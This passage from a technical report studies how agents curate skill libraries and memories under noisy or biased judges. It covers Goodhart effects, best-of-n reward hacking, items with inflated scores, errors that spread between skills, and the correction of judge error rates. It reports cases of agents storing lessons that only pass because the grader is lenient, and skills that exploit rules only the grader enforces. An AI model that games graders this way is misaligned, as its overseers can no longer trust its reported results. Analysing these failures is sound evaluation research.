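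Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments such as grids that an agent has to cross. They explain this by treating the agent's possible behaviours as a solid with flat faces. Training moves the agent through the solid in the direction that most increases the proxy. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction that most increases the true reward, both rewards rise at first. When the agent reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

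Stopping early enough avoided the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This account is a better fit for an agent that keeps rewriting its skills to raise their scores than for one that chooses from a fixed list.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue that as n grows, the true value of the highest-scoring of n items changes direction at most once. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Gui and colleagues' analysis allows more changes of direction, up to the number in the curve of average true value against score rank. Increasing n until true value first declines is therefore sure to be best only if that curve has a single peak.

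Gui and colleagues also checked whether stricter selection lowered accuracy in 65 combinations of task and reward model, using 32 stored answers per problem. In six combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six involved programming problems from MBPP+, the benchmark that supplied *Ratchet*'s main test. With one reward model, accuracy peaked when the highest-scoring of two answers was chosen and was 5.9 points lower when the choice was from 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

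One of those three was a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, which lost 16.5 points. Kwa and colleagues had earlier tested a Starling model of that size and found roughly normal scores on chatbot text, which they took as a sign of light-tailed errors. They also warned that the errors were probably not independent of quality. The shape of the score distribution alone can't show whether the top-scoring items are good. In Gui and colleagues' data, the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where strict selection would fail.

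This is a problem for methods that use the scores to decide how strictly to select. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) selects more cautiously when many candidates score near the maximum. It reports better results than fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice and preference tests, so the shape of the score distribution may still be informative on some tasks.

### Keeping the best or removing the worst

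Most skill scores are averages of pass/fail trials, so their errors can't exceed 1 and the power-law results don't strictly apply. If the judge is accurate and every skill has the same number of trials, selecting more strictly on pass rate can't lower the expected true pass rate of the selected skills, because more passes always make a high true rate more likely relative to a low one. The same holds if the judge has the same false-pass and false-fail rates on every skill, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1.

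Bounding the scores doesn't protect against inflated items. Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-n selection depends only on the ranking, so an inflated item needs only the highest score to be chosen. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of Goodhart's law for a broad class of rewards, because the winning score grows slowly with n. However, this slow growth doesn't limit how much harm the winning item does.

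For the two libraries from the start of this section, the table gives the average true effect of the items each selection rule picks from 100.

| Rule | No inflated items | 1% inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | −0.002 |
| Remove the lowest-scoring tenth | +0.004 | +0.002 |
| Keep scores above 0 | +0.018 | +0.014 |
| Keep scores above 0.10 | +0.032 | +0.020 |
| Keep scores above 0.20 | +0.049 | −0.005 |
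| Pick one of the top ten at random | +0.039 | +0.016 |
| Keep only the top scorer | +0.056 | −0.106 |

Removing the worst tenth never catches an inflated item, but it raises the inflated share of the library only from 1% to 1.1%. Keeping only the top scorer leaves nothing but an inflated item whenever the library contains one. A moderate threshold works best when inflated items are present, and picking at random from the top ten avoids most of the loss.

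These averages leave out the value of what the curator throws away. About half of the ordinary items have a positive true effect, but only about 19 in 100 score above 0.10, so a threshold of 0.10 discards at least 31 useful items per 100. The version of *Ratchet* that retired nearly its whole library lost most of its benefit this way, with no sign of inflated skills.

Selection can also become stricter without anyone changing the rule. A cap of 50 skills keeps the top third of 150 candidates but the top 1% of 5,000. If 1% of candidates have inflated scores, a pool of 5,000 contains about 50 such candidates, enough to fill the library. A router that always picks the highest-scoring skill has a similar effect, because it applies the strictest rule to the skills a lenient curator has kept.

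### Evidence that would settle it for a real library

The top scorers are the items to check. If chance is the only problem, an item that measured +0.28 should fall to about +0.06 in new trials with the same judge. Inflated items and excellent items will both score about +0.5 again, but a trusted evaluation of the items whose scores hold up can tell them apart. A random sample of the library would be much less useful, since it would need about 300 items to have a 95% chance of including an inflated one.

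Gui and colleagues tested a version of this check. On half of the problems, they compared the true accuracy of the top-scoring answers with the average, and limited the number of candidates if the top answers were worse. They then tested the limit on the other half. In the six failing combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points over choosing the best of 32, and so did a softer rule that favours high ranks without always taking the top one. Across all 65 combinations, the limit raised accuracy by less than one point. A standard measure of how well the reward model ranks answers predicted the failures about as well as the check did. The check covers only the pool sizes it tests, and 32 candidates will seldom expose a fault that affects one item in 1,000.

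*Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes monitoring the correlation between proxy and true reward during training, and treats a drift towards zero as a sign of trouble. This test would give false alarms to a curator that measures only its selected items, because the correlation among those items also falls when selection works well. Comparing the average true effect of the top scorers with that of the items just below them is a better guide.

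Existing results from skill libraries don't settle whether stricter selection makes the result worse. In *SkillTV-Bench*, letting a lenient judge choose among ten attempts roughly doubled the success rate, so selection at that strictness helped. But a few SkillsBench skills disclosed a rule that only the grader enforced, and a ranking by gain would put them near the top. Nobody has shown that these skills are harmful. Regrading their runs with a test that accepts every answer the instructions allow would show whether a strict curator would merely overrate them or would keep them in place of better ones.

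## Do wrong decisions get corrected or build up?

A later review may undo a curator's earlier mistake, depending partly on the kind of mistake. A harmful skill that stays in the library keeps running, and each run adds a result that can count against it. A good skill that has been removed produces no more results, so nothing corrects the low score that got it removed.

Suppose each review carries an independent 2% chance of removing a good skill by mistake. The skill survives 50 reviews with probability 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so a library of 100 good skills would lose about 64 of them on average. A harmful skill that each review catches only 10% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of lasting as long. Repeated review therefore removes nearly all the harmful skills, but also most of the good ones. The risk of a mistaken removal can be higher than 2%. A skill with a true pass rate of 0.55 has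 nearly a 3% chance of recording 0.45 or less over 100 trials, which is low enough for *Ratchet* to retire it.

The risks accumulate like this only if each review uses fresh trials, such as the latest 100. If the curator instead scores a skill on its whole record, the risk for the same skill is nearly 3% after 100 trials, about 0.3% after 200 and about 0.03% after 300, so the total stays close to 3%. However, scoring on the whole record responds slowly to change. If a skill has passed 55% of 1,000 trials and a software update then cuts its true pass rate to 20%, its pass rate over the whole record takes another 400 trials to fall to 45%.

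Denrell and March described this asymmetry in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), long before language-model agents, and called it the hot stove effect. They show that any process that repeats what has succeeded is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and especially against risky and novel ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, but it also makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

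Hiding a skill less often doesn't remove the problem. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a learner keeps sampling an option that looks inferior, but less often. Suppose two skills both have a true pass rate of 0.50. The first passes three of its first ten trials and the second passes seven, so the router gives the first skill ten more trials and the second 90 more. If each passes half of its new trials, their recorded rates end at 0.40 and 0.52. The second skill's overestimate has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.02, while the first skill's underestimate has only halved, from 0.20 to 0.10.

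### What a wrong deletion costs

Losing a good item matters less if others do the same job. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026, ICML workshop) compared rules for deleting memories from a store limited to 50. Each memory recorded an attempt at a household task in ALFWorld. The simplest rule deleted the oldest memory. Reddy's own system, TraceRetain, deleted the memory with the lowest score, based on features such as whether the attempt succeeded, how often the agent had retrieved the memory and how much it duplicated others. One version used fixed weights for these features and another used weights found by automated search.

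In two runs of 100 ALFWorld tasks each, the agent completed an average of 86 tasks without memory and 97.5 with an unlimited store. With the store limited to 50 memories, it averaged 96 when it deleted the oldest memory, 97.5 with TraceRetain's fixed weights and 96 with its searched weights. In one of the runs, deleting memories at random worked as well as using the fixed weights. ALFWorld has only six types of task, so a store of 50 can hold about eight examples of each, and losing one hardly matters. The agent also keeps writing new memories, which can replace the lost ones.

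Reddy then added three failed attempts at the same task after every real memory, so that 75% of the entries were distractors. The rules now differed more in what they retrieved. The share of retrieved memories that were both successful and relevant fell from 15.8% to 3.8% when the agent deleted the oldest entry, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% with the searched weights. Task success differed far less. The agent completed 94 tasks when it deleted the oldest entry, 97 with the searched weights, 95 with an unlimited store and 88 without memory. This was a single run, and Reddy treats differences of this size as inconclusive. The test also favoured TraceRetain, which penalises failure, because the distractors were correctly labelled as failures.

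Deletion does more damage when the tasks change. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, gave agents a skill store of limited size and moved them from one area of mathematics to another. When the agents moved from geometry to number theory, new skills displaced geometry skills that had been useful. In another sequence, accuracy on algebra kept falling as the agent learned later subjects. Nothing was wrong with the deleted skills, which would have scored well again if algebra had returned. A version that merged skills and tried to preserve the older ones lost much less.

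### How kept errors spread

A harmful skill that isn't removed can lower the pass rate on its own tasks and also pass its mistake on to new skills, even if they never mention the original skill. The agent writes new skills from its attempts, and the skills in its context shaped those attempts. The model that writes a new skill may also see the old ones.

Such errors die out only if the curator removes harmful skills faster than they spread. Suppose each harmful skill leads, on average, to 0.2 new ones per round, and the curator then removes 10% of all harmful skills. Their number changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per round, so it grows even though the curator keeps removing some. If the curator removes 20%, the factor is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the errors slowly disappear.

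Ye and colleagues watched one mistake spread this way. Their web agent had to find travel distances on a map site that sometimes failed to load. When it failed, the agent used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points over the earth's surface and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent stored the method as a lesson. The earlier the lesson entered its memory, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks. The researchers had given the agent the benchmark's own verdicts instead of a model judge's, so the mistake didn't come from a lenient judge.

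The order of tasks also matters. Ye and colleagues noticed that WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks, usually starts with easier ones. In that order, the memory system ReasoningBank had the 1.5-point advantage described earlier, but in two shuffled orders it averaged 4.5 points worse than no memory. In the first shuffle, the pass rate was 54.8% without memory, 49.8% with ReasoningBank and 49.1% with Agent Workflow Memory, the other system they tested. ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order on a second benchmark.

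Later experience did not reliably correct bad memories, so a poor start mattered more. The researchers found many lessons that the agent could never use, such as advice to call an API (a direct interface to the site's software) when it had only a browser. They told the model that writes the memories what the grader had checked, which actions had failed and what the browser could not do. This recovered about 31% of the loss from shuffling, but the agent still did worse than without memory. Neither system deletes memories because of poor results, so the experiment shows how errors accumulate without curation, and a curator might have prevented some of that accumulation.

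### Is contamination irreversible?

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about how errors spread, which is that contamination is "structurally irreversible" because deleting a faulty skill leaves behind the skills that inherited its faults. A curator should therefore test skills before admitting them.

Their agent worked through 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 for five rounds, with three attempts at each task, and a program checked the results. One version admitted every new skill. Another admitted a skill only if it had the right format, didn't lower the pass rate on 14 separate tasks, and passed a language model's check for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. A final step added skills to the active library one at a time, and only when they improved the library's overall performance.

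| Round | Pass rate, no gate | Skills, no gate | Pass rate, gate | Skills, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The researchers then tried to repair the ungated library, which by their more precise figures had lost 12.3 points since round three. Deleting eight skills they identified as the sources of harm recovered 1.7 points. Deleting every descendant of those skills as well brought the total recovered to 6.7 points, leaving 5.6 unrecovered. In one case, a faulty skill about git, a system for tracking versions of code, had led to two more skills on merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the faulty skill, those two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven git tasks.

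This is evidence that deleting a few harmful skills is a poor repair, but not that the damage is irreversible. The ungated library only grew, so the 179 skills of round five include all 105 from round three. Deleting the 74 newer skills would restore the earlier library exactly, and because the model's weights never changed, the earlier pass rate should return too, apart from chance. Shang and colleagues say that no later operation can restore the earlier state, but they overlook this deletion. They also object that existing libraries don't record which skills were in view when the agent wrote a new one, but developers can start recording this.

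Going back to round three would also discard any good skills the agent learned later. The better argument for the gate is that the gated version finished ten points above the ungated version's best round, so the gate did more than stop the decline. The claim of irreversibility does fit systems that also train the model's weights as they go.

The numbers are also less certain than they appear in the argument. A recovery of 1.7 points is two or three attempts out of 150. The researchers accept that their confidence intervals, about 30 points wide, overlap in the middle rounds. They rely instead on the shapes of the two curves, which they say chance could not produce with 50 tasks. But five scores in random order would rise to a single peak and then fall about 12% of the time. The gated version's steady rise is harder to explain by luck. Both curves, though, come from the tasks the agent learned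 on. On 200 simpler command-line tasks from another benchmark, the supposedly contaminated library still helped. The agent solved 57.5% with three handwritten skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with the gated one.

If a round yields about 35 candidate skills, as it did without the gate, the gate needs about 490 runs to test them all on 14 tasks, compared with 150 for the learning itself. The test is also noisy. On tasks the agent passes half the time, a skill with no effect would fail the comparison over 40% of the time. Like a deleted skill, a rejected candidate produces no results that could reveal a wrong rejection.

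### Rewriting and deleting

Some systems revise their memories instead of only adding and removing them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. GPT-5.4 wrote general lessons from the correct solutions it was given. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the results show it as the share it still solved.) When it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it kept solving every one, even after 50 rounds of revision.

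A larger test used 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. With memory, its average accuracy fell from 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles to 38.5% after ten. The paper also reports that the model could no longer solve about a third of the puzzles in any of ten runs. Some of that loss is regression to the mean. The researchers had chosen only puzzles with at least one success, so ten new runs without memory would probably have missed a few too.

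The team repeated the process, forbidding different operations each time, to find out which part causes the damage. All versions received the same solutions in the same order.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, rewrite and delete lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
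| Keep the original solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Accuracy rose by 14.0 points when the model, which could previously only add lessons, was also allowed to delete them. It then fell by 20.8 points when the model was allowed to rewrite them too. The researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step, but having the old lessons in view while writing new ones lowered accuracy almost as much, by 20.0 points. This 20.0-point drop is better evidence of contamination than the rollback test, because both versions used the same source material and every solution was correct.

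The deletions here followed the model's own judgement, not recorded pass rates, so they are weak evidence about a curator that deletes on noisy scores. They do suggest that a curator should keep the original record and avoid repeatedly rewriting a doubtful item to repair it. This is in some tension with the merging that Yu and colleagues recommend, since merging is a form of rewriting. A merge that archives both originals would at least be reversible.

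Letting a stronger agent manage its own memory didn't prevent the decline. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four models full control over what to keep, revise and delete. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and ended at 18%. Measuring from the peak somewhat exaggerates the falls, but it doesn't explain why two of the four models ended below their scores without memory.

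### Waiting for confidence

The most direct protection against wrongful removal is to require more evidence before removing an item. TrackRL (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*) trains a small model by reinforcement learning while managing a skill library. Like ASSAY, it hides skills at random and compares success rates with and without each one. A skill's estimated utility, u, is the average difference over many tasks, with more weight on recent ones. The variation between tasks gives a standard error, SE.

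A new skill can't leave the library until it has taken part in a minimum number of comparisons. After that, the system removes it as harmful only if the upper confidence bound on its utility is below zero:

u + λ × SE < 0

where λ sets how cautious the test is. With λ at 2, a skill with a true utility of +0.05 and a standard error of 0.05 would need an estimate below −0.10, which has about a 0.1% chance at any one review. A rule that removed every skill with a negative estimate would delete it 16% of the time.

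Mildly harmful skills stay for a long time under this rule. If a skill lowers a pass rate near one half by five points, the rule has an even chance of removing it only once the standard error falls to 0.025. That takes about 800 runs with the skill and 800 without, and the runs with it lose about 40 successes. A skill that lowers the pass rate by 20 points needs only about 50 runs of each kind. Repeated reviews also make wrong removals more likely. A skill with no effect has about a 2.3% chance of removal at one review, but a 69% chance over 50 independent reviews. A betting test like the one in *PACE* avoids this because its error limit holds however many times the data are checked.

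In practice, TrackRL made few of its decisions using this strict rule. It removed most skills because the library was over capacity, and the capacity rule evicts any skill with enough comparisons and an estimated utility of zero or less, regardless of its standard error. When no skill meets those conditions, TrackRL lets the library exceed its limit, which at least protects new skills.

Zhu and colleagues report that the trained model completed 78.1% of familiar ALFWorld tasks with its skill library, while a version that never removed skills completed 71.9%. Without any skills, the two models completed 72.7% and 53.1%, respectively. These results support removing skills, but they don't compare the confidence bound with a simpler cut-off.

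TrackRL also makes one kind of mistake permanent. When it removes a skill as harmful, it rejects any new skill that closely resembles the removed one. A skill that hurt performance early in training might help a more capable version of the model later, but TrackRL would still reject it. By contrast, if TrackRL retires a skill because the model seems to have mastered the task, it can write the skill again after later failures.

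### Retirement and retesting

Reversible retirement, as in *Ratchet*, avoids that problem, but the curator needs to keep a retired skill's log as well as its text. Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, analyse a decision-maker whose accumulated information resets to a baseline after every rejection. A curator that deletes a skill's log is in the same position, because if the agent later writes the skill again, its trials start from zero.

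A retired skill returns only if something prompts the curator to look at it again. Suppose each review wrongly retires 2% of the good skills in use, and occasional retests give each retired good skill a 10% chance of returning before the next review. In the long run, the share of good skills that are in use settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or about 83%. Without retests, that share would be 36% after 50 reviews and still falling.

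Retests also bring back some harmful skills. If each review retires 10% of those in use and retests mistakenly restore 2% of those retired, about 17% of harmful skills will be in use at any time, instead of almost none. Denrell and March describe this trade-off. Whether retesting is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful skill can do, which a curator can reduce by retesting in a sandbox or on low-stakes tasks. The extra runs also cost money, so retests make most sense for skills that were close to the threshold or that served rare tasks.

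### When the judge is biased

All of these remedies depend on new results differing from the old ones when the old ones were wrong. This holds for chance error but not for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. A gain rule still works with a judge that is equally lenient or strict in every run, so the table covers a judge whose errors depend on the skill.

| Remedy | Random errors | Judge favours a harmful skill | Judge marks down a good skill |
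|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of trials | Fewer wrong removals | The skill stays | Wrong removal comes later |
| Upper confidence bound | Wrong removals become rare | The skill stays | Wrong removal becomes near certain |
| Retesting | Most good skills return | The skill returns if it ever left | The skill usually fails again |
| Testing before admission | Some good skills fail | The skill gets in | The skill stays out |
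| Restoring an earlier library | Works if scores have fallen | Scores don't fall, so nobody restores it | The skill returns, then leaves again |

Suppose the earlier skill, whose list of completed checks raises the judge's false-pass rate from 0.10 to 0.30, also lowers the true pass rate from 0.50 to 0.40. The measured gain is then +0.03. With λ at 2, the confidence rule has about a 0.8% chance of removing the skill after 100 runs in each condition and about 0.04% after 1,000. With an accurate judge, the chance after 1,000 would be about 99%.

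Under a pass-rate rule, retesting usually fails to restore a wrongly retired skill, even if the judge treats every skill alike. In the earlier example, a strict judge reports a good skill's pass rate as about 0.41 instead of 0.55. A retest of 100 trials has about a 19% chance of putting the skill above the 0.45 threshold, and if it does, the next review will probably retire the skill again. With 1,000 trials, the chance of clearing the threshold is below 1%.

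False passes also speed up contamination, because many agents write new skills from attempts that appear to have succeeded. In the earlier example, each harmful skill leads to 0.2 more per round. If false passes keep the curator from removing any harmful skills, their number grows by 20% per round instead of 8%. Reddy's distractors would also be harder to filter out. If a judge passed 40% of them, the store would contain 1.2 distractors marked as successes for every real memory, so more than half of its apparent successes would be failures.

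## How much trusted evaluation would repair the signal?

A curator can find a judge's repeated mistakes only by comparing its verdicts with results from a better source, such as a sound test or a careful human grader. This trusted evaluation usually costs far more per run than a language model does, so the curator needs to know how few trusted results are enough.

### Correcting for known error rates

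If the curator knows the judge's false-pass rate α and false-fail rate β, it can undo their effect. Solving the earlier formula for the reported rate q gives the true pass rate:

p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

If β is 0 and α is 0.30, a skill with a reported rate of 0.44 has a true rate of 0.14/0.70 = 0.20.

The curator has to estimate α by showing the judge known failures. With 100 of them, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.30 × 0.70/100), or about 0.046. An error in α changes the estimate of p by (1 − p)/(1 − α) times as much, which is about 1.14 here. The 95% margin of error on p is therefore 1.96 × 1.14 × 0.046, or about 0.10, even if the curator knows q exactly. Halving that margin takes 400 known failures.

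A margin of 0.10 is small enough to retire this skill under a cut-off of 0.45. A skill with a true rate of 0.40 has a margin of about 0.08, so the curator still can't decide whether to retire it. Running the skill more often won't help, because the uncertainty is in α. The curator uses the same α for every skill, so one bad estimate can push a group of skills across the cut-off at once.

This correction is worthwhile only when one estimate of α is used for many skills. A person would have to grade about 125 runs of the first skill to find 100 failures, and those 125 grades would already give that skill's pass rate to within 0.07 without the correction.

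The correction also needs a fairly good judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates in *SkillTV-Bench* (79% and 9%), the divisor is 0.12. For a skill that passes 20% of its runs, calibrating on the 156 known failures in that test would give a margin of error of about 0.43.

### When error rates vary

Using one α for every skill assumes the judge passes failures at the same rate for every skill. Suppose the judge passes 30% of failures on average but 50% of the failures from one skill, which truly succeeds 25% of the time. The reported rate is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.625. The correction lowers this only to 0.46, so the curator keeps the skill. Collecting more known failures from the whole library wouldn't fix this error, because it would only confirm that the average is 0.30.

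Human checks of automatic grading show variation of this kind. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of visual search in crowded images, had people review 1,800 automatic grades from six runs of 300 questions. They found 61 false passes and only three false fails. The review lowered one Gemini 3.1 Pro run by three points and left another run of the same model unchanged, which reversed their order. Applying a single correction to every reported rate couldn't have done this, because it keeps skills or models in the same order.

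*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) reports a larger difference for automatic grades of answers to questions about long conversations. The grades matched the human verdict in 92 of 99 randomly drawn cases, but in only 14 of 21 additional cases.

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each group of tasks would help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate and offers a version that lets them differ between groups. Each group then needs its own trusted results, so ten groups would need 1,000 known failures at 100 per group.

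The judge's error rates can also change over time. If a curator removes the skills whose failures the judge detects, the remaining skills will be those whose failures the judge misses, so an α measured in the first round will be too low by the tenth. Planted defects, which *The Blind Curator* recommends, could also lead to an underestimate of α if they are easier to spot than the agent's own mistakes. New models may change the rates too. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats fitness for future use as a separate property that developers should test.

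### Auditing a random sample

A curator can avoid estimating α by auditing a random sample of each skill's own runs. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 runs of a skill and a person also grades 100 of them, chosen at random. The judge passes 62 of those 100 and the person passes 41, so the judge's pass rate is about 21 percentage points too high. If the judge passes 60% of the other 900 runs, the corrected pass rate is 60% − 21% = 39%.

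This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right answer on average even if the judge's scores for that skill are too high. But with a weak judge, the result can be less precise than the 100 human grades alone. Giving the judge's scores less weight prevents that.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much the judge's scores can add. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true results, each trusted result is worth at most

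1 / (1 − r²)

trusted results without a judge, however many runs the judge scores. They then proved that r² is at most one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the agent succeeds. The judge can then at best halve the number of trusted results needed.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, and the judge catches every failure but also rejects an equal number of successes. The judge is right 90% of the time, and r² is about 0.44, so 100 trusted results combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 180 trusted results without them. The saving is small because the judge's mistakes are as common as the failures the curator is trying to count.

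The limit covers pass/fail verdicts, audits chosen at random, and any method that is correct on average and doesn't model the content of the tasks. It applies when the judge is right no more often than the skill succeeds. It also applies when the judge is right no more often than the skill fails, because swapping "pass" and "fail" changes neither the correlation nor the agreement. This second case matters for the bad skills a curator most wants to catch, since a judge will usually be right more often than a bad skill succeeds. For example, a judge that is right 75% of the time can at best halve the audits for a skill that passes 20% of its runs.

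In *SkillTV-Bench*, a judge that marked every run as a failure would have been right 77% of the time. The judge with refined instructions, which separated successes from failures best, was right about 58% of the time. Its error rates imply an r² of only about 0.05 between its verdicts and the trusted results, so 100 trusted results combined with its verdicts would be about as informative as 105 trusted results alone. For a skill that passes half its runs, a judge that wrongly passed 5% of failures and wrongly failed 5% of successes would make the trusted results about five times as informative.

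Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on a multiple-choice test and on chatbot answers rated by experts. With pass/fail verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. They also show that even a judge that is right 95% of the time can score one skill five points too high and another five points too low, so skills less than ten points apart may appear in the wrong order.

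A curator can use its audits more efficiently than by sampling at random, because it only needs to decide whether to keep each skill, not measure its exact pass rate. If it accepts a 5% risk of retiring a skill whose true pass rate is exactly at the 0.45 cut-off, it needs roughly 35 trusted results for an 80% chance of catching a skill with a true pass rate of 0.25, but about 600 for one at 0.40. The worst skills therefore take far fewer audits to confirm. Checking is also more worthwhile on tasks where it is much easier than doing the work, because the judge may then be right far more often than the agent.

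### When most of the evidence is false

The worst-case bounds earlier in the report are of little use once false results outnumber genuine ones. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies that situation. In its semi-verified model, a known fraction of a large dataset is genuine and the rest can be anything, but the learner also has a few verified examples.

Without verified examples, the problem has no single answer. Suppose 30% of the users who rate a library are honest. The other 70% can include two more groups of the same size, each consistent within itself and each preferring different skills. A learner can't tell from the ratings which of the three groups is honest, but it can narrow the possibilities to a short list and then use the verified examples to choose from it. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

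This theory is almost no help in estimating a single skill's pass rate. It limits the error in an estimated average to roughly the standard deviation of the genuine results divided by the square root of the genuine share. Pass/fail results can have a standard deviation of 0.5, so if a quarter of them are genuine, the limit is about 1, and no estimate between 0 and 1 can be off by more than that anyway.

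The theory is more useful when many users rate many items. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants the best items from a large collection when most raters may be colluding. Reliable raters should rank the items in roughly the same way, so they form one large group. The method finds the large groups and compares each group's ratings with the manager's own ratings of a few random items.

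The number of items the manager has to rate doesn't grow with the collection. Selecting the top tenth with an average quality within 0.1 of the best possible takes around 1,000 ratings, leaving out constants and logarithms. That is only 1% of the items in a hub with 100,000 skills, but a curator with 100 skills could check each one ten times with the same effort. The raters' workload is much less practical. If half of them are reliable, the same formula gives around 800,000 ratings per rater, although the researchers think this number could come down.

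The guarantee also assumes that reliable raters make independent mistakes. Language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all prefer confident wrong answers, there is no reliable group to find. Later work has extended the theory without removing such assumptions. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives guarantees for learning simple threshold rules when most workers are adversarial, but it restricts how the rest can err. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced lists of inaccurate answers, so choosing the best one still left a large error.

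### Judges that cannot solve the task

Some judges are beyond correction. *Competence, Not Accuracy* models a judge with no reference answer as solving the problem itself and passing any answer that matches its own. Let c be the chance that the judge's solution is right and k the number of possible answers. If its wrong solutions are spread evenly, it passes correct answers at rate c and wrong ones at rate (1 − c)/(k − 1). The divisor in the correction formula becomes:

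1 − α − β = (ck − 1) / (k − 1)

A judge with c = 1/k, the score from guessing, passes right and wrong answers equally often, so no signal can be recovered from its verdicts. Scoring above that level isn't enough, because a judge and an agent with similar training may choose the same wrong answer.

The researchers tested this on SkillOpt, a system that repeatedly edits a skill and keeps an edit if the score improves. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of research mathematics problems with five options, close to the 20% expected from guessing. It scored a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. On factual questions, it solved 57% and scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time.

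Published test scores make judges look more competent than this. Sonnet scored 84.0% on a graduate-level science test when the researchers ignored questions on which it ran out of space before answering, and 62.6% when they counted those questions as failures. It scored 54.7% on a similar but less widely circulated set of questions.

Judges then decided which edits to keep. On factual questions, a judge that clearly beat chance accepted no harmful edits but rejected 44% of the helpful ones. A judge that didn't clearly beat chance accepted a third of the harmful edits. Yet the better judge's final skills scored 82.5%, the worse judge's 84.2%, and skills chosen at random 87.5%. With three runs per condition, these differences may be luck. Testing whether a judge beat chance predicted what kind of mistake it would make, but not whether using it would improve the agent.

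### Metrics built from ten examples

A curator with very few trusted results could use them to build a new metric instead of correcting an old judge. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues evolve metrics from small detectors that each look for one kind of flaw. The system searches for combinations that agree with ten reference items, and it also uses the consensus over ungraded outputs. The final audit uses separate reference items that the search never reads. The resulting metric is easier to inspect than a language model's verdict.

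Ten items can't identify a good metric by themselves. If each item needs a pass/fail verdict, a metric that assigns verdicts by coin toss will get all ten right one time in 1,024. A search through 1,000 such metrics has a 62% chance of finding one with a perfect score. Consensus among the detectors can reject some of these metrics, but it will also favour a mistake that most of the detectors share. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the separate audit set, which must be large enough to expose a metric that scored perfectly by luck.

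Many systems lack a trusted audit. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of research on self-improving systems, found 14 studies in which the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of them report no fixed outside reference to govern those changes.

### Deterministic checks in production

Deterministic checks are fixed rules that a program applies the same way every time, such as checking that an output file exists. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) argues that these checks should be able to overrule a language-model judge, and never the reverse. Wahi draws on several months of running systems that rewrite the instructions for agents that review contracts and code.

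In one case, a data-loading fault labelled a contract compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent noticed the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong, and the system then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The error was in the trusted data, so a correction based on those labels would have supported the deletion.

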